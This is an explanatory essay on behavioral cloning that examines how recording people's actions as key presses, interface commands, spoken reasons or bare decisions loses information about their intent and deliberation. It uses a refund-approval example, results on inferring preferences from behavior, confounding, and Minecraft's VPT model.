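# How the Choice of Action Space Limits What a Behavioral Clone Can Learn from People

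## What a behavioral clone learns from, and four ways to record the same act

Behavioral cloning is a way to build a program that imitates people. Engineers record people doing a task, pair what each person saw with what they did, and train a model to predict the actions from the observations. The model can then do the task in the person's place. Researchers have cloned the behavior of pilots in flight simulators, Minecraft players, car drivers and people using desktop software.

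Behavioral cloning goes back to at least 1992, when Claude Sammut and three colleagues altered a flight simulator to log the pilot's control movements. Three people flew the same seven-stage flight plan 30 times each, and the flights produced about 90,000 logged events (Bain and Sammut, 2001, *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*). A rule-finding program turned the log into an autopilot. One take-off rule was roughly that if the plane is moving and its nose is no more than 4 degrees up, the autopilot pulls back hard on the stick. The autopilot flew more smoothly than the people had, but its rules contained, in Bain and Sammut's words, "no representation of goals". Hand-written code tracked the stage of the flight and switched to the rules for that stage. The clone could fail entirely in situations outside the recorded flights.

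### From recordings to a policy

An observation is what the person could see at one moment, now usually one image of the screen. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task that pairs each observation with the action the person took. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses the term only for recordings that include the actions, so a screen video alone is not a demonstration until someone works out what the person pressed. A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the observations so far.

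Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning, which means fitting it to examples that come with the right answer attached. The right answer is whatever the person did. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the work behind a well-known Minecraft clone, write the objective for one recording as:

minimize over θ:  Σ −log π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t),  summed over t = 1 … T

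The index t numbers the moments of the recording, and T is the last moment. The observation at moment t is o_t, and a_t is the action the person took then. The policy is π, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The vertical bar means "given", so π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) is the probability the network assigned to the person's action at moment t, given the observations up to and including that moment. The minus logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts θ to make the total penalty as small as possible.

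The observations in the formula stop at o_t. A policy that has to act cannot look at what happens next, and Baker and colleagues point out that it must therefore infer the person's intent from the past alone. (An inverse dynamics model, a network that names an action after seeing the frames on both sides of it, has a much easier job.)

Suppose 100 refund requests look exactly alike on the screen, and workers approved 70 of them. If the policy gives approval the probability p, its total penalty is −70 log p − 30 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7. The clone therefore learns how often people approve such a request. It would learn the same 0.7 whether 70 workers were certain or all 100 wavered and 70 happened to approve. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make a related point with a driver at a crossroads, where the recording shows "turn right" but not how strongly the driver preferred that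 turn.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that behavioral cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the demonstrations reveal the correct action for any given state. Both assumptions are doubtful for people at work. For example, a support worker may approve a refund because of a phone call that no screen recording contains. *Physical AI* (2026) also warns that a clone that predicts well may still act badly, because its actions can lead to situations the demonstrations never covered.

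Two methods related to cloning use different material. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximize a reward that someone has specified. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's behavior the reward the person seems to be pursuing. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis therefore see it as studying why the expert acts, whereas cloning copies how the expert acts.

### What counts as an action

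The formula doesn't define a_t, so a designer has to choose an action space before training starts. An action space is the set of outputs that count as actions, together with how often the model must choose one. The designer specifies a vocabulary (the kinds of action), the parameters each kind takes, such as screen coordinates or a string of text, and a rate of choice.

Current systems differ widely on all of these. In Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, every key press, key release and scroll is a separate symbol, horizontal and vertical mouse travel each fall into one of 49 size classes, and the model runs at 30 frames a second. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) gives a game-playing model mouse movements, mouse clicks and key presses, plus a "no-op" for doing nothing, and has it choose every 50 to 100 milliseconds. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,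 2025) uses a dozen interface commands, such as click(x, y) or write(text), that each sum up many raw input events. Its model chooses once per screenshot, regardless of how much time has passed. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests Minecraft commands such as Mine(object, position). These are abstracted actions, meaning high-level actions that something else must still turn into key presses and mouse movement.

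Granularity is how much behavior one action covers, from a few milliseconds of input to a whole decision. It can vary widely even within one dataset. A typical desktop task in OpenCUA produces thousands of low-level signals, which the team's software reduces to an average of 18.6 steps. The flight-simulator group also had to choose a granularity earlier, because their rule-finder could not handle continuous stick positions. They divided the positions into ranges, and Bain and Sammut note that badly chosen ranges make the controls too fine or too coarse.

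Philosophers have mostly not found it simple to pick one of these descriptions as the real action and treat the rest as summaries of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry retells an example of Donald Davidson's in which someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, without meaning to, alerts a burglar. For Davidson these are three descriptions of a single action, which is intentional under the first two and unintentional under the third.

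*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme, labeling each recorded computer session at four linked levels: the operations, what each operation does in the interface, the method, and the goal. Clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S are different operations, but their labels match at higher levels. In the study, blind and sighted people doing the same tasks used sharply different inputs but largely the same methods. A clone of the inputs would therefore have to learn two quite different behaviors, while a clone of the methods would mostly have to learn one.

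### One refund, four records

A customer asks a shop for a refund on a kettle that arrived cracked, and attaches a photo. Her request comes on day 33, and the shop's limit is 30 days. A support worker skims the message and types "no" in the answer box. Then he reads the request properly, scrolling to the end. He pauses for four seconds, deletes "no", types "yes" and clicks Send. The recording starts when he stops scrolling.

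| Version | The act on record | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Key and mouse events, in seconds | 0.00 scrolling stops; 4.00 Backspace down, 4.07 up; 4.19 Backspace down, 4.26 up; 4.55 Y down, 4.62 up; 4.70 E down, 4.78 up; 4.86 S down, 4.93 up; 5.10 to 5.58 mouse moves; 5.66 left button down at (912, 640), 5.74 up | What he looked at and thought about for four seconds; why the answer changed |
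| (b) Interface commands | press(backspace), press(backspace), write("yes"), click(912, 640) | All of that, plus the pause itself, the typing rhythm, and the path and speed of the mouse |
| (c) A sentence he might say | "It came broken and there's a photo, so I'll let it through even though she's late." | Every input and its timing; the first answer; any consideration he leaves out |
| (d) The decision | approve | The first answer, the pause, the wording, the reason |

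Version (a) is close to what real recorders capture. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) logs mouse button presses and releases, key presses, scrolls, the length of each drag in milliseconds and a thinned-out trail of mouse positions, and confirms that whole sessions can be replayed from the log. A replay of the refund could be just as faithful without showing why the person paused for four seconds. He might have been weighing the 30-day limit, rereading the last line or answering a colleague. If the model must choose an action 20 times a second, the pause becomes 80 null actions, time steps in which the person presses nothing and moves nothing. In training, each is an example whose right answer is "do nothing".

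A log also doesn't show which observation prompted each action. Bain and Sammut write that a pilot takes at least a second to respond to something sudden and often prepares the response before the event occurs. They therefore paired each control movement with the state of the plane some time earlier, but they had to guess the interval. In the refund log, the Backspace at 4.00 seconds may likewise be a response to the photo, which had been on the screen for some time.

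A few mechanical rules turn (a) into (b), and they can remove signs of what the person was thinking. OpenCUA, by Wang and colleagues, keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement and merges consecutive key presses into a string. The recorder for *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) treats keystrokes within one second as a single text entry. The worker pressed all five keys in under a second, so that rule would combine them into one action. The abandoned "no" would survive only if the recorder wrote backspaces into the text instead of applying them. OpenCUA has a wait() command for pauses, but in the published breakdown of 41,428 tasks, the other commands account for all of the actions, to within rounding. A clone trained on those commands therefore has practically no examples of a person stopping to think.

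Version (c) is the only one that mentions the photo or the deadline as a reason. It is also a separate act from the approval, done for a listener. Sammut, in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (1996), observed that skilled operators usually know which goals they are pursuing but cannot put the skill itself into words, so a sentence like this is probably better evidence of what the approval was for than of how the worker arrived at it. Most recordings have no such sentence. The Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, had recordings of the task, the screenshots, the actions and their results, but the annotators had not explained each step. A model wrote the explanations afterwards, and a filter kept those that fit the action. An explanation produced this way for the click on Send would be plausible by design, but it might not be the worker's.

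Version (d), which records only the decision "approve", keeps the least detail of the four but is the most useful for many purposes. The record is the same whether a worker types the answer, pastes a template or presses a shortcut. It also makes the whole episode a single training example, while version (a), at 20 choices a second, makes about 115. A manager who only wants to forecast refunds may need nothing more. But a clone trained on (d) cannot learn to hesitate over the same requests as the worker, or to notice a missing photo for the same reason he would.

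### Intent and deliberation

Those are two separate failings. Intent is the person's goal or reason for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry distinguishes the intention to do something later, the intention *with which* someone acts, and doing a thing intentionally. The second matters most for cloning, and here the worker typed "yes" with the intention of making up for a broken delivery. Deliberation is the weighing, remembering and checking before an action. It corresponds to what the encyclopedia's *Practical Reason* entry describes as settling what to do by reflection, by assessing the considerations for and against the alternatives.

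Intent and deliberation can vary independently. A colleague who also wants to put a broken delivery right, but knows this customer, might approve at a glance. She shares the first worker's intent but does almost none of his deliberating. A third worker might consider the crack, the photo, and the three late days, just as the first did, but approve because he is afraid of a bad rating. His intent is different. The records of all three are identical in version (d). Version (a) distinguishes the quick colleague because she doesn't pause, but it may not distinguish the other two from each other.

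The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action uses a case of this kind to explain Davidson's account of reasons. Larry goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes for the haircut, and his walk to the shop would look the same either way. An observer might find out which desire he acted on by seeing whether he still goes when Gus is out of soda. The clone's designer can partly solve the same problem by comparing a worker's responses to requests that differ in the right respects. Together, these can show what the worker cares about, even if no single approval does.

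Suppose the shop records another hundred thousand refunds. If they include cracked kettles without photos and late requests for undamaged goods, a clone might learn that the photo counts for more than the date. But if the software stores only "approve" and "refuse", the extra cases will not recover any of the four-second pauses. The third worker's fear of a bad rating may never have changed a keystroke, in which case recording more keystrokes would not reveal it either.

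## Three ways a record of behavior can leave out intent and deliberation

A little information theory makes it possible to state exactly how much a recording loses when its designer drops something like the four-second pause.

### How much an encoding can lose

Let A be everything the recorder captured of what a worker did, including timing to the millisecond, and let O be what he could see on the screen. Let Z be a hidden state, a fact about the worker that the recorder does not capture directly, such as whether he reread the message before answering. An encoding is a function φ (phi) that turns the raw events A into φ(A), the actions the clone trains on. For example, one encoding merges key presses into write("yes"), and another reduces the whole episode to "approve".

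Mutual information, written I(Z; A | O), is the number of bits by which knowing A would reduce an observer's uncertainty about Z, if the observer already knew O. According to the data-processing inequality, no encoding can increase it:

I(Z; φ(A) | O) ≤ I(Z; A | O)

The proof is short. Anyone who has A can compute φ(A), so the two together are worth exactly as much as A alone. That total splits into two parts:

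I(Z; A | O) = I(Z; φ(A) | O) + I(Z; A | φ(A), O)

The last term is the loss, the information about Z that the raw events would add to the encoded actions. It can't be negative. It is zero when the deleted detail carries no further information about Z, which is probably true of the exact pixel where the worker clicked Send.

Suppose workers reread the message in half of all cases, and nothing on the screen shows which half. A long pause comes before Send in 80% of the cases with rereading and 20% of those without. Before looking at the log, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the worker reread the message, as with a coin toss. If there is a long pause, the observer can be 80% sure that the worker reread it, and if there is none, 80% sure that he didn't. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, so the pause provides about 0.28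 bits of information about rereading. An encoding that drops pauses provides none, assuming nothing else in the log differs between cases with and without rereading.

A partial loss can remove a larger share of the information than of the pauses. If the recorder missed half of the long pauses at random, the record would carry about 0.09 bits, a third of the original, because the absence of a recorded pause would no longer be very informative.

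The inequality concerns an ideal observer with unlimited data, so it doesn't imply that a network will learn more from the finer log. When recordings are scarce, a coarse encoding often produces the better clone. The loss also depends on the choice of Z. The label "approve" preserves whether the customer got her money but discards all information about the pause.

### Discarded, outweighed and unexpressed information

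Discarded information is information that the raw recording contained and the encoding deleted. The pause is a simple example, and a different encoding φ can restore it if somebody kept the raw log. A designer can't estimate the loss just by listing the deleted fields, because one field may repeat information in another or be needed to interpret it. Suppose that workers who reread the message nearly always scroll back to the top first. An encoding that keeps the scrolling but drops all timing then deletes the pause but hardly any information about rereading. Deleting one field can also make another less informative. A slow typist pauses often anyway, so a pause may mean little until one knows how fast the person types. If the encoding keeps the pause but deletes the typing rhythm, the pause becomes much less informative.

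Outweighed information is still in the encoded data, but in so few training examples that the loss hardly rewards learning it. At 20 choices a second the refund makes about 115 examples, of which 80 are null actions. Say that only one of the 115, the first letter of the answer, has anything to do with the decision. A clone that knows only that workers approve 70% of such requests pays an average penalty of about 0.61 there. If it learned to predict every decision perfectly from the photo and the date, it would save that 0.61. But it would save 0.81 by raising its probability for each of the 80 null actions from 0.98 to 0.99. A very small improvement at predicting stillness is worth more, by this measure, than everything there is to know about refunds. (Filtering out null actions changes the balance.)

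A clone that ignores the photo for no visible reason is hard to diagnose, because an engineer can't tell from its behavior alone whether the information was outweighed or discarded. Whether information is outweighed depends on the training run as well as the encoding, since a large enough network with enough recordings would eventually learn both the stillness and the decision. One check is to train a separate small model to predict only Z from the encoded data. If that model succeeds, the encoding kept the information.

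Unexpressed information never showed in any recorded act, so no encoding of the recording can restore it. The third worker's fear of a bad rating probably belongs in this category. His eye movements are a less obvious case, because they are something he did. He may have looked at the date for a second and then at the photo, but a recorder without an eye tracker would not capture it. If the shop bought eye trackers, the glance would no longer be unexpressed. To detect the fear, the shop would need another method, perhaps asking him or comparing his answers to customers who can leave ratings with his answers to customers who can't. If those answers differ, the fear shows in the recordings as a whole, though not in this refund.

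### Why the representations do not form one ladder

Three of the four versions of the refund can be ranked from fine to coarse. Given the screen to show what each click hit, software can compute the interface commands from the key and mouse events, and the decision from the commands. By the inequality, each version therefore holds at most as much information about any Z as the one before it.

The spoken sentence doesn't fit in that order because it can't be computed from the key presses. Where one worker says "It came broken and there's a photo", another could press the same keys at the same milliseconds and say that he was worried about his rating. The sentence is an additional recording, which may contain more information about the worker's intent than the whole key log but none about how long the worker hesitated. Together, the sentence and the log contain at least as much information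 as either one alone. This is true even if people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable, because an ideal observer would know how far to discount them.

Even two encodings of the same key log can each leave out information that the other keeps. For example, a file of pause lengths and a file of commands without timing can both be computed from the log, but neither can be computed from the other.

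Explanations that a model writes afterwards, like those added to the Qwen-CUA recordings, look like version (c), but the inequality still applies to them. The model computes them from the screenshots and the logged actions, so they cannot add any information about this worker's reasons. They may still help, because they state a likely reason in a form that a network can easily learn from.

### One policy, many possible wants

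Even if the shop had a perfect log and a clone had learned everything in it, the log would not be enough to determine what the worker wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue for this in five steps in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

1. Behavior comes from two things. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and stands for what the person wants. A planner p turns those wants into a policy π, and contains all of the person's skill, habits, biases and mistakes. In symbols, p(R) = π.
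2. An observer can see π but neither p nor R. Armstrong and Mindermann grant the observer perfect knowledge of π in every possible situation, so further recording can't help.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into π. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Observation by itself therefore rules out no reward function.
4. A preference for simple explanations does not single out the right pair either.
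5. The observer must therefore add assumptions about what people want or how well they plan, and those assumptions cannot come from observation alone.

For the fourth step, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. They build three absurd pairs that fit any behavior. In the first, our support worker wants nothing and just does what he does. In the second, he wants exactly the action he takes in each situation. In the third, he dislikes exactly those actions and always does what he likes least. The program for each pair is only a few lines longer than a program for the behavior itself, and no pair that fits the behavior can have a much shorter program than that, so the absurd explanations are among the simplest available.

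A sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length that reverses both the wants and the planner. A competent worker who wants to help customers with broken kettles approves the refund, and so does a worker who wants to harm them but reliably picks the worst way to do it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's habits are biases, and by how much. This is the weakest part of their argument. Human behavior is complicated, so the shortest program that produces it could be a sensible explanation, even a very long one. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, since they have to contain the behavior too. Physicists could invent equally contrived laws to fit their data, yet simplicity is still useful to them. Even without the conjecture, the reversed twin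 remains a problem because it is only a few symbols longer than the original, and the third step doesn't depend on simplicity.

Their poker example is closer to cloning. Alice has a full house, and only one possible hand would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money, and worked out from the cards that she would probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win big, and judged from his manner that he had the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but they differ in whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner. A record of her deliberation, such as where she looked, would therefore be evidence of her intent, but only under the assumption that people look at what matters to them.

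A clone needs information about a worker's intent only because real recordings cover few situations; with his policy for every possible situation, it could imitate him perfectly without that information. A worker who approves requests out of sympathy and one who approves them out of fear may make the same decision on every recorded request, then decide differently once the shop abolishes ratings. The same problem applies to beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) starts from the premise that behavior only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about the world, and examines which actions remain possible for the agent once its circumstances change.

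### Testing the reply that modest assumptions are enough

People often agree about what someone else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that shared assumptions make this possible. The natural reply to their argument is to write such assumptions down. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-run value to them. Under this assumption, if workers approve 70% of a certain kind of request, approving is worth ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more to them than refusing.

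An assumption of this kind greatly narrows the set. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment and for a planner that fits the assumption, only two kinds of change to the reward leave the behavior the same. One alters the reward for things that never happen. The other, potential shaping, adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it on leaving, so no course of action gains overall. The assumption rules out the malicious twin because it excludes his planner.

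But the assumption has to be roughly true. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far it could be relaxed. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares had a positive or negative value. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about risks, and half also acted with random noise. A neural network then inferred the squares' values from the demonstrators' behavior. To score each result, they planned optimally with the inferred values and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

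| What the method assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Plans in the same way across tasks, and nearly perfectly | 86.4% |
| Plans in the same way across tasks, and the wants are known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Plans in the same way across tasks | 2.6% |

So the reply holds up, in that a loose assumption of competence was enough to recover most of the reward. Without it the method recovered almost nothing, as expected from the impossibility argument. But on new grids with the same values and different walls, the method that had scored 2.6% predicted moves best, getting 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves right, against 63.6% for the method that assumed near-perfect planning. This should worry anyone who clones behavior, because an engineer who looked only at prediction accuracy would have picked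 the method that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

These were simulated people on toy grids, and the network was a mediocre planner. Replacing it with an exact planning model raised the score for a perfect demonstrator from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a constant planner is also doubtful for real people, because the same person may have different biases in different tasks.

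Any written-down model of human planning will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how quickly small errors in it grow. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. When actions are continuous, like the exact position of a mouse, they can always construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes and whose inferred wants are nevertheless badly wrong. The construction is contrived, though. It changes the person's probabilities at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. The encouraging theorem covers people whose choices respond smoothly to their wants, so that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate more never makes them switch to vanilla. For them,

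expected squared error in the inferred wants ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply the choices respond. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid tasks and in a lunar-landing game, including with demonstrations from real people. They also found a simple navigation task in which the smoothness condition fails, and they assumed from the start that the correct model would identify the wants uniquely. Their result therefore answers the worry about slightly wrong assumptions, but not the worry about having none.

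Mistakes can even help an observer infer what a person prefers, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes they are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a perfectly rational person moves away from a hole whatever lies beyond it, so their behavior doesn't show which of two prizes they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals their preference.

Attention is harder to assume away, and not knowing what a person noticed makes it hard to tell intent from deliberation. If a worker's decisions never depend on the date of a request, he may not care about the date, or he may not have noticed it. A single number for how rational he is cannot distinguish these cases. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations by having the robot ask for more demonstrations in which the person pays attention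 to the neglected features. The model then treats the person as careful about those features in the new demonstrations and careless about the rest, while assuming that what the person wants stayed the same throughout. The method needs the new recordings because re-encoding the first demonstrations could not have shown whether the person didn't care about a feature or didn't notice it.

### When the person acts on something the clone cannot see

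The 70% approval rate could also reflect information that the workers had and the record lacks. Economists who model sequences of choices usually assume that each person picks the best available option, and that choices look random because the person could see facts the researcher could not, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Under that assumption, none of the 100 workers was undecided, and the 30 who refused may have just learned something from a phone call with the customer.

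An unobserved confounder is a factor that the clone cannot observe and that affects both what the person does and how well it turns out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with drone footage of a highway. A driver follows another car, which slows down half of the time. The driver sees its tail light, eases off when it slows and accelerates when it doesn't, and so keeps the right distance every time, for a value of α. The drone's camera doesn't pick up the tail light, so a clone trained on the footage learns only that drivers accelerate half of the time. The clone accelerates at random half of the time and gets the distance right in half of the cases, for a value of 0.5α.

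The clone is flawless by the standard of its training, since it reproduces the recorded frequency exactly, and more footage wouldn't change anything. The driver's action reveals the one bit that describes the tail light's state, but the clone has to choose its own action before it could learn anything from the driver's. A finer record of the pedal wouldn't help either, because the missing information has to be added to the clone's observations rather than to its action space.

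Inferring what the driver wants also fails. The driver accelerated and eased off only at the right moments, so both actions always went well in the footage. Standard inverse reinforcement learning therefore treats all choices as equally good, and the resulting policy also earns 0.5α. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a similar case in which the driver hears car horns but the data are purely visual.

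A theorem in the introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues gives two conditions under which a clone matches the expert's average performance. There is no unobserved confounding, and the clone's inputs include every recorded factor on which the person's action directly depended. The clone then only has to copy how often the person takes each action given those inputs, and nobody needs to know what counts as good performance. The person's behavior can be random as long as the randomness is connected to the outcome only through the person's actions. In a variant of the highway example, the driver accelerates 90% of the time because of random slips, and the clone does too, so both score 0.9α.

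A weaker condition is sometimes enough. For each action, either the clone's inputs must account for every other connection between the action and the outcome, or the action must no longer affect the outcome once the clone's own policy chooses the later actions. Suppose an unrecorded phone call influences the first answer a worker types, but a second step then sets the final answer from the photo alone. The clone may get the first answer wrong without affecting the refund. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gave a complete test of this kind for single decisions, which uses a diagram of what influences what to determine whether imitation is possible. For office work, somebody would have to draw that diagram from knowledge of the job.

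If the test fails, regularities in the data may still be usable. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes factors that only the expert sees from noise that neither the expert nor the clone sees. Its method corrects for the noise using the earlier part of each recording, which helps to predict what the clone sees now. The method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks.

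Showing a clone every available input can make it imitate an expert less well than showing it a selected set. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 10,000 random environments for each of four diagrams. In one diagram, a clone that used every available input missed the expert's performance by 0.13% on average, compared with 0.04% for a clone whose inputs were chosen by the weaker condition. In another, a clone that used only the factors on which the expert directly relied missed by 0.20%, compared with 0.05% for the clone with chosen inputs. The gaps are small because the environments were random, but they can be much larger, as the highway example shows. For the refund shop, the phone call matters far more than this choice among inputs, and a transcript on the worker's screen would let the clone observe the call, so it would no longer be a confounder.

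## Key presses as actions

At every tick of a fixed clock, a key-level clone chooses which keys and mouse buttons are down and how far the mouse moves, as in version (a) of the refund. This encoding discards very little, so when such a clone misses what a person was trying to do, the reason is usually how it learned from the data or something that no recorder captured. The best-documented key-level clone is VPT, a Minecraft-playing model that OpenAI published in 2022.

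### A Minecraft player made from key presses

Minecraft sets no goal. Players start with empty hands and can hit trees to get logs, make the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, then use the table to make wooden tools and later stone, iron and diamond ones. VPT's network takes in the screen, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, and 20 times a second it chooses which of 20 buttons to press and how to move the mouse. Baker and colleagues trained it on about 70,000 hours of online video, for which a second model had inferred the missing key presses.

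At this rate, even simple tasks take long chains of actions. Getting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that pressed the attack button at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

| Item | Typical time for a proficient player | Actions at 20 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 50 seconds | 970 |
| Wooden tools | 1.2 minutes | 1,390 |
| Stone tools | 2.3 minutes | 2,790 |
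| Diamond tools | over 20 minutes | 24,000 |

The clone learned to chop trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals, and take items from village chests. It also learned pillar jumping, in which the player rises by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while contractors whom OpenAI paid to play made 5.44.

Some of this gap may come from the comparison itself, since the people in the videos were not the contractors and may have played differently. Further training on narrower recordings suggests that the clone also lacked a consistent aim. With videos of the first minutes in a new world, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. With 420 hours of contractors who had ten minutes to build a simple house, its total crafting rose 59-fold, and it made wooden and stone tools for the first time. Everyone in the second set was pursuing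 the same purpose, so the model no longer had to guess it from the screen. (Those recordings also came from the same version of the game as the test, which probably helped.)

How well a model predicted the web videos was a poor guide to how well it played. Of three model sizes, the smallest predicted the videos worst but played best before the extra training. After that training, the ranking by play reversed.

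### What reinforcement learning added

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world, which no clone had done. The model earned points for each item on the way, such as 1 for a crafting table and 4 for an iron pickaxe, and 8 for each diamond pickaxe. It played about 1.4 million games.

A network that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The general clone mined iron ore and built furnaces but never smelted iron. The clone with extra training on early-game videos made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same objective did the same in 57%, 15% and 12% of games, respectively.

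The clone mainly gave the model sensible things to try. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the model's action probabilities close to those of the original clone. Without this penalty, the model got no further than collecting logs and making planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it lost skills such as smelting before it reached the stage where they earned rewards. So the clone had learned more from the recordings than it showed when playing on its own.

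The human demonstrations had not taught the model what its skills were for, at least not well enough for it to carry out a twenty-minute project. The researchers supplied that guidance with a list of points to earn, but the points could still encourage the wrong behavior. The quickest way to earn points for stone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, which leaves behind the crafting table needed for the next tool. A player who intends to make a stone pickaxe picks the table up first. The trained model did learn to go back to tables it had placed, but only from the later rewards.

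### Deleting the moments when nothing happens

The most common action people take in a tick of Minecraft is to do nothing. These null actions make up 35% of all their actions, but early versions of the clone chose them much more often, frequently over 95% of the time.

A clone that matched people's frequencies exactly would stand still 35% of the time, so the high share of null actions in the data can't be the whole explanation. A feedback loop probably contributed. If people's pauses last one second on average, the chance that they start moving again at each still tick is 1 in 20, and to be still 35% of the time they must begin a pause at about 1 in 37 of the other ticks. A clone that gets everything else right but puts the chance of starting again at 1 in 40 will stand still 52% of the time. At 1 in 200, it will stand still 84% of the time. The first of these errors adds only about 0.01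 to the average penalty at a still tick. It is also an easy error to make, because people move again when they finish a thought, and the screen may look the same throughout the pause, leaving the clone no cue for when to move.

Baker and colleagues dealt with the problem by deleting frames. They compared four versions of the data: one with all null actions kept, one with all of them removed, one with only runs of three or more removed, and one with only runs of 21 or more removed. Deletion generally raised crafting rates, and removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other two filters. They learned this only after training their largest models, for which earlier tests had favored removing every null action.

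They list some reasons why a player might do nothing: waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions, or getting a glass of water. The player might also be thinking, and the log records all of these as the same zeros. At 20 ticks a second, a run of three zeros lasts 150 milliseconds, so the filter that worked best keeps the tiny gaps between key presses and deletes every pause long enough for a player to consider anything. Even the mildest filter would remove the refund worker's four-second pause. Filtering discards information about when people stop to think, which was already outweighed in the unfiltered data.

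After the frames from a pause are cut, the remaining frames may still show signs of it. If a zombie crosses the field while the player stands still, it will seem to jump between remaining frames, and a model with a memory of earlier frames could learn from that. Nothing moves on the refund screen, so the cut would be invisible there.

The higher crafting rates are good evidence that the deletion made the clone more productive, but they don't show whether it became worse at waiting. Later teams have mostly accepted the same tradeoff. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, found that their clone of console players also chose null actions too often when trained on the raw recordings, so they kept only stretches in which the player was acting at least half of the time, which left 55% of the data. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*,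 told the people who recorded games for their model, Pixels2Play, to leave out waiting periods, and the judges who later rated the clone's play counted idleness as a fault. Both choices are defensible for action games, but the judges would have marked the clone down even for pausing where a person would stop to think.

*Game-TARS*, a paper from ByteDance, objects to deleting null actions because some situations require waiting. It also reports unusually direct evidence that pausing and thinking go together. When asked to say their thoughts aloud, some players stopped playing to speak, and a large amount of the recorded reasoning was attached to null actions.

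### Choosing buttons separately or together

A network that controls a keyboard must give a probability to every combination of keys. The simplest method is a factored distribution, which treats each key as an independent choice with its own probability. VPT initially used this method.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a situation in which half of the players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop the item they are holding. Each of the four buttons is down half of the time, so the best a factored model can do is to give each a probability of 1/2. For any particular combination of the four it then gets

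P(forward, attack, left, drop) = ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16

The factored model gives all 16 combinations equal probability, but people use only two of them. The model therefore does something a person would do only 1 time in 8. The rest of the time it might walk forward and throw away its sword, or press nothing. A model that treated each combination as a single action would have an average penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, in this situation. The factored model's penalty is four times as large, and more data cannot reduce it.

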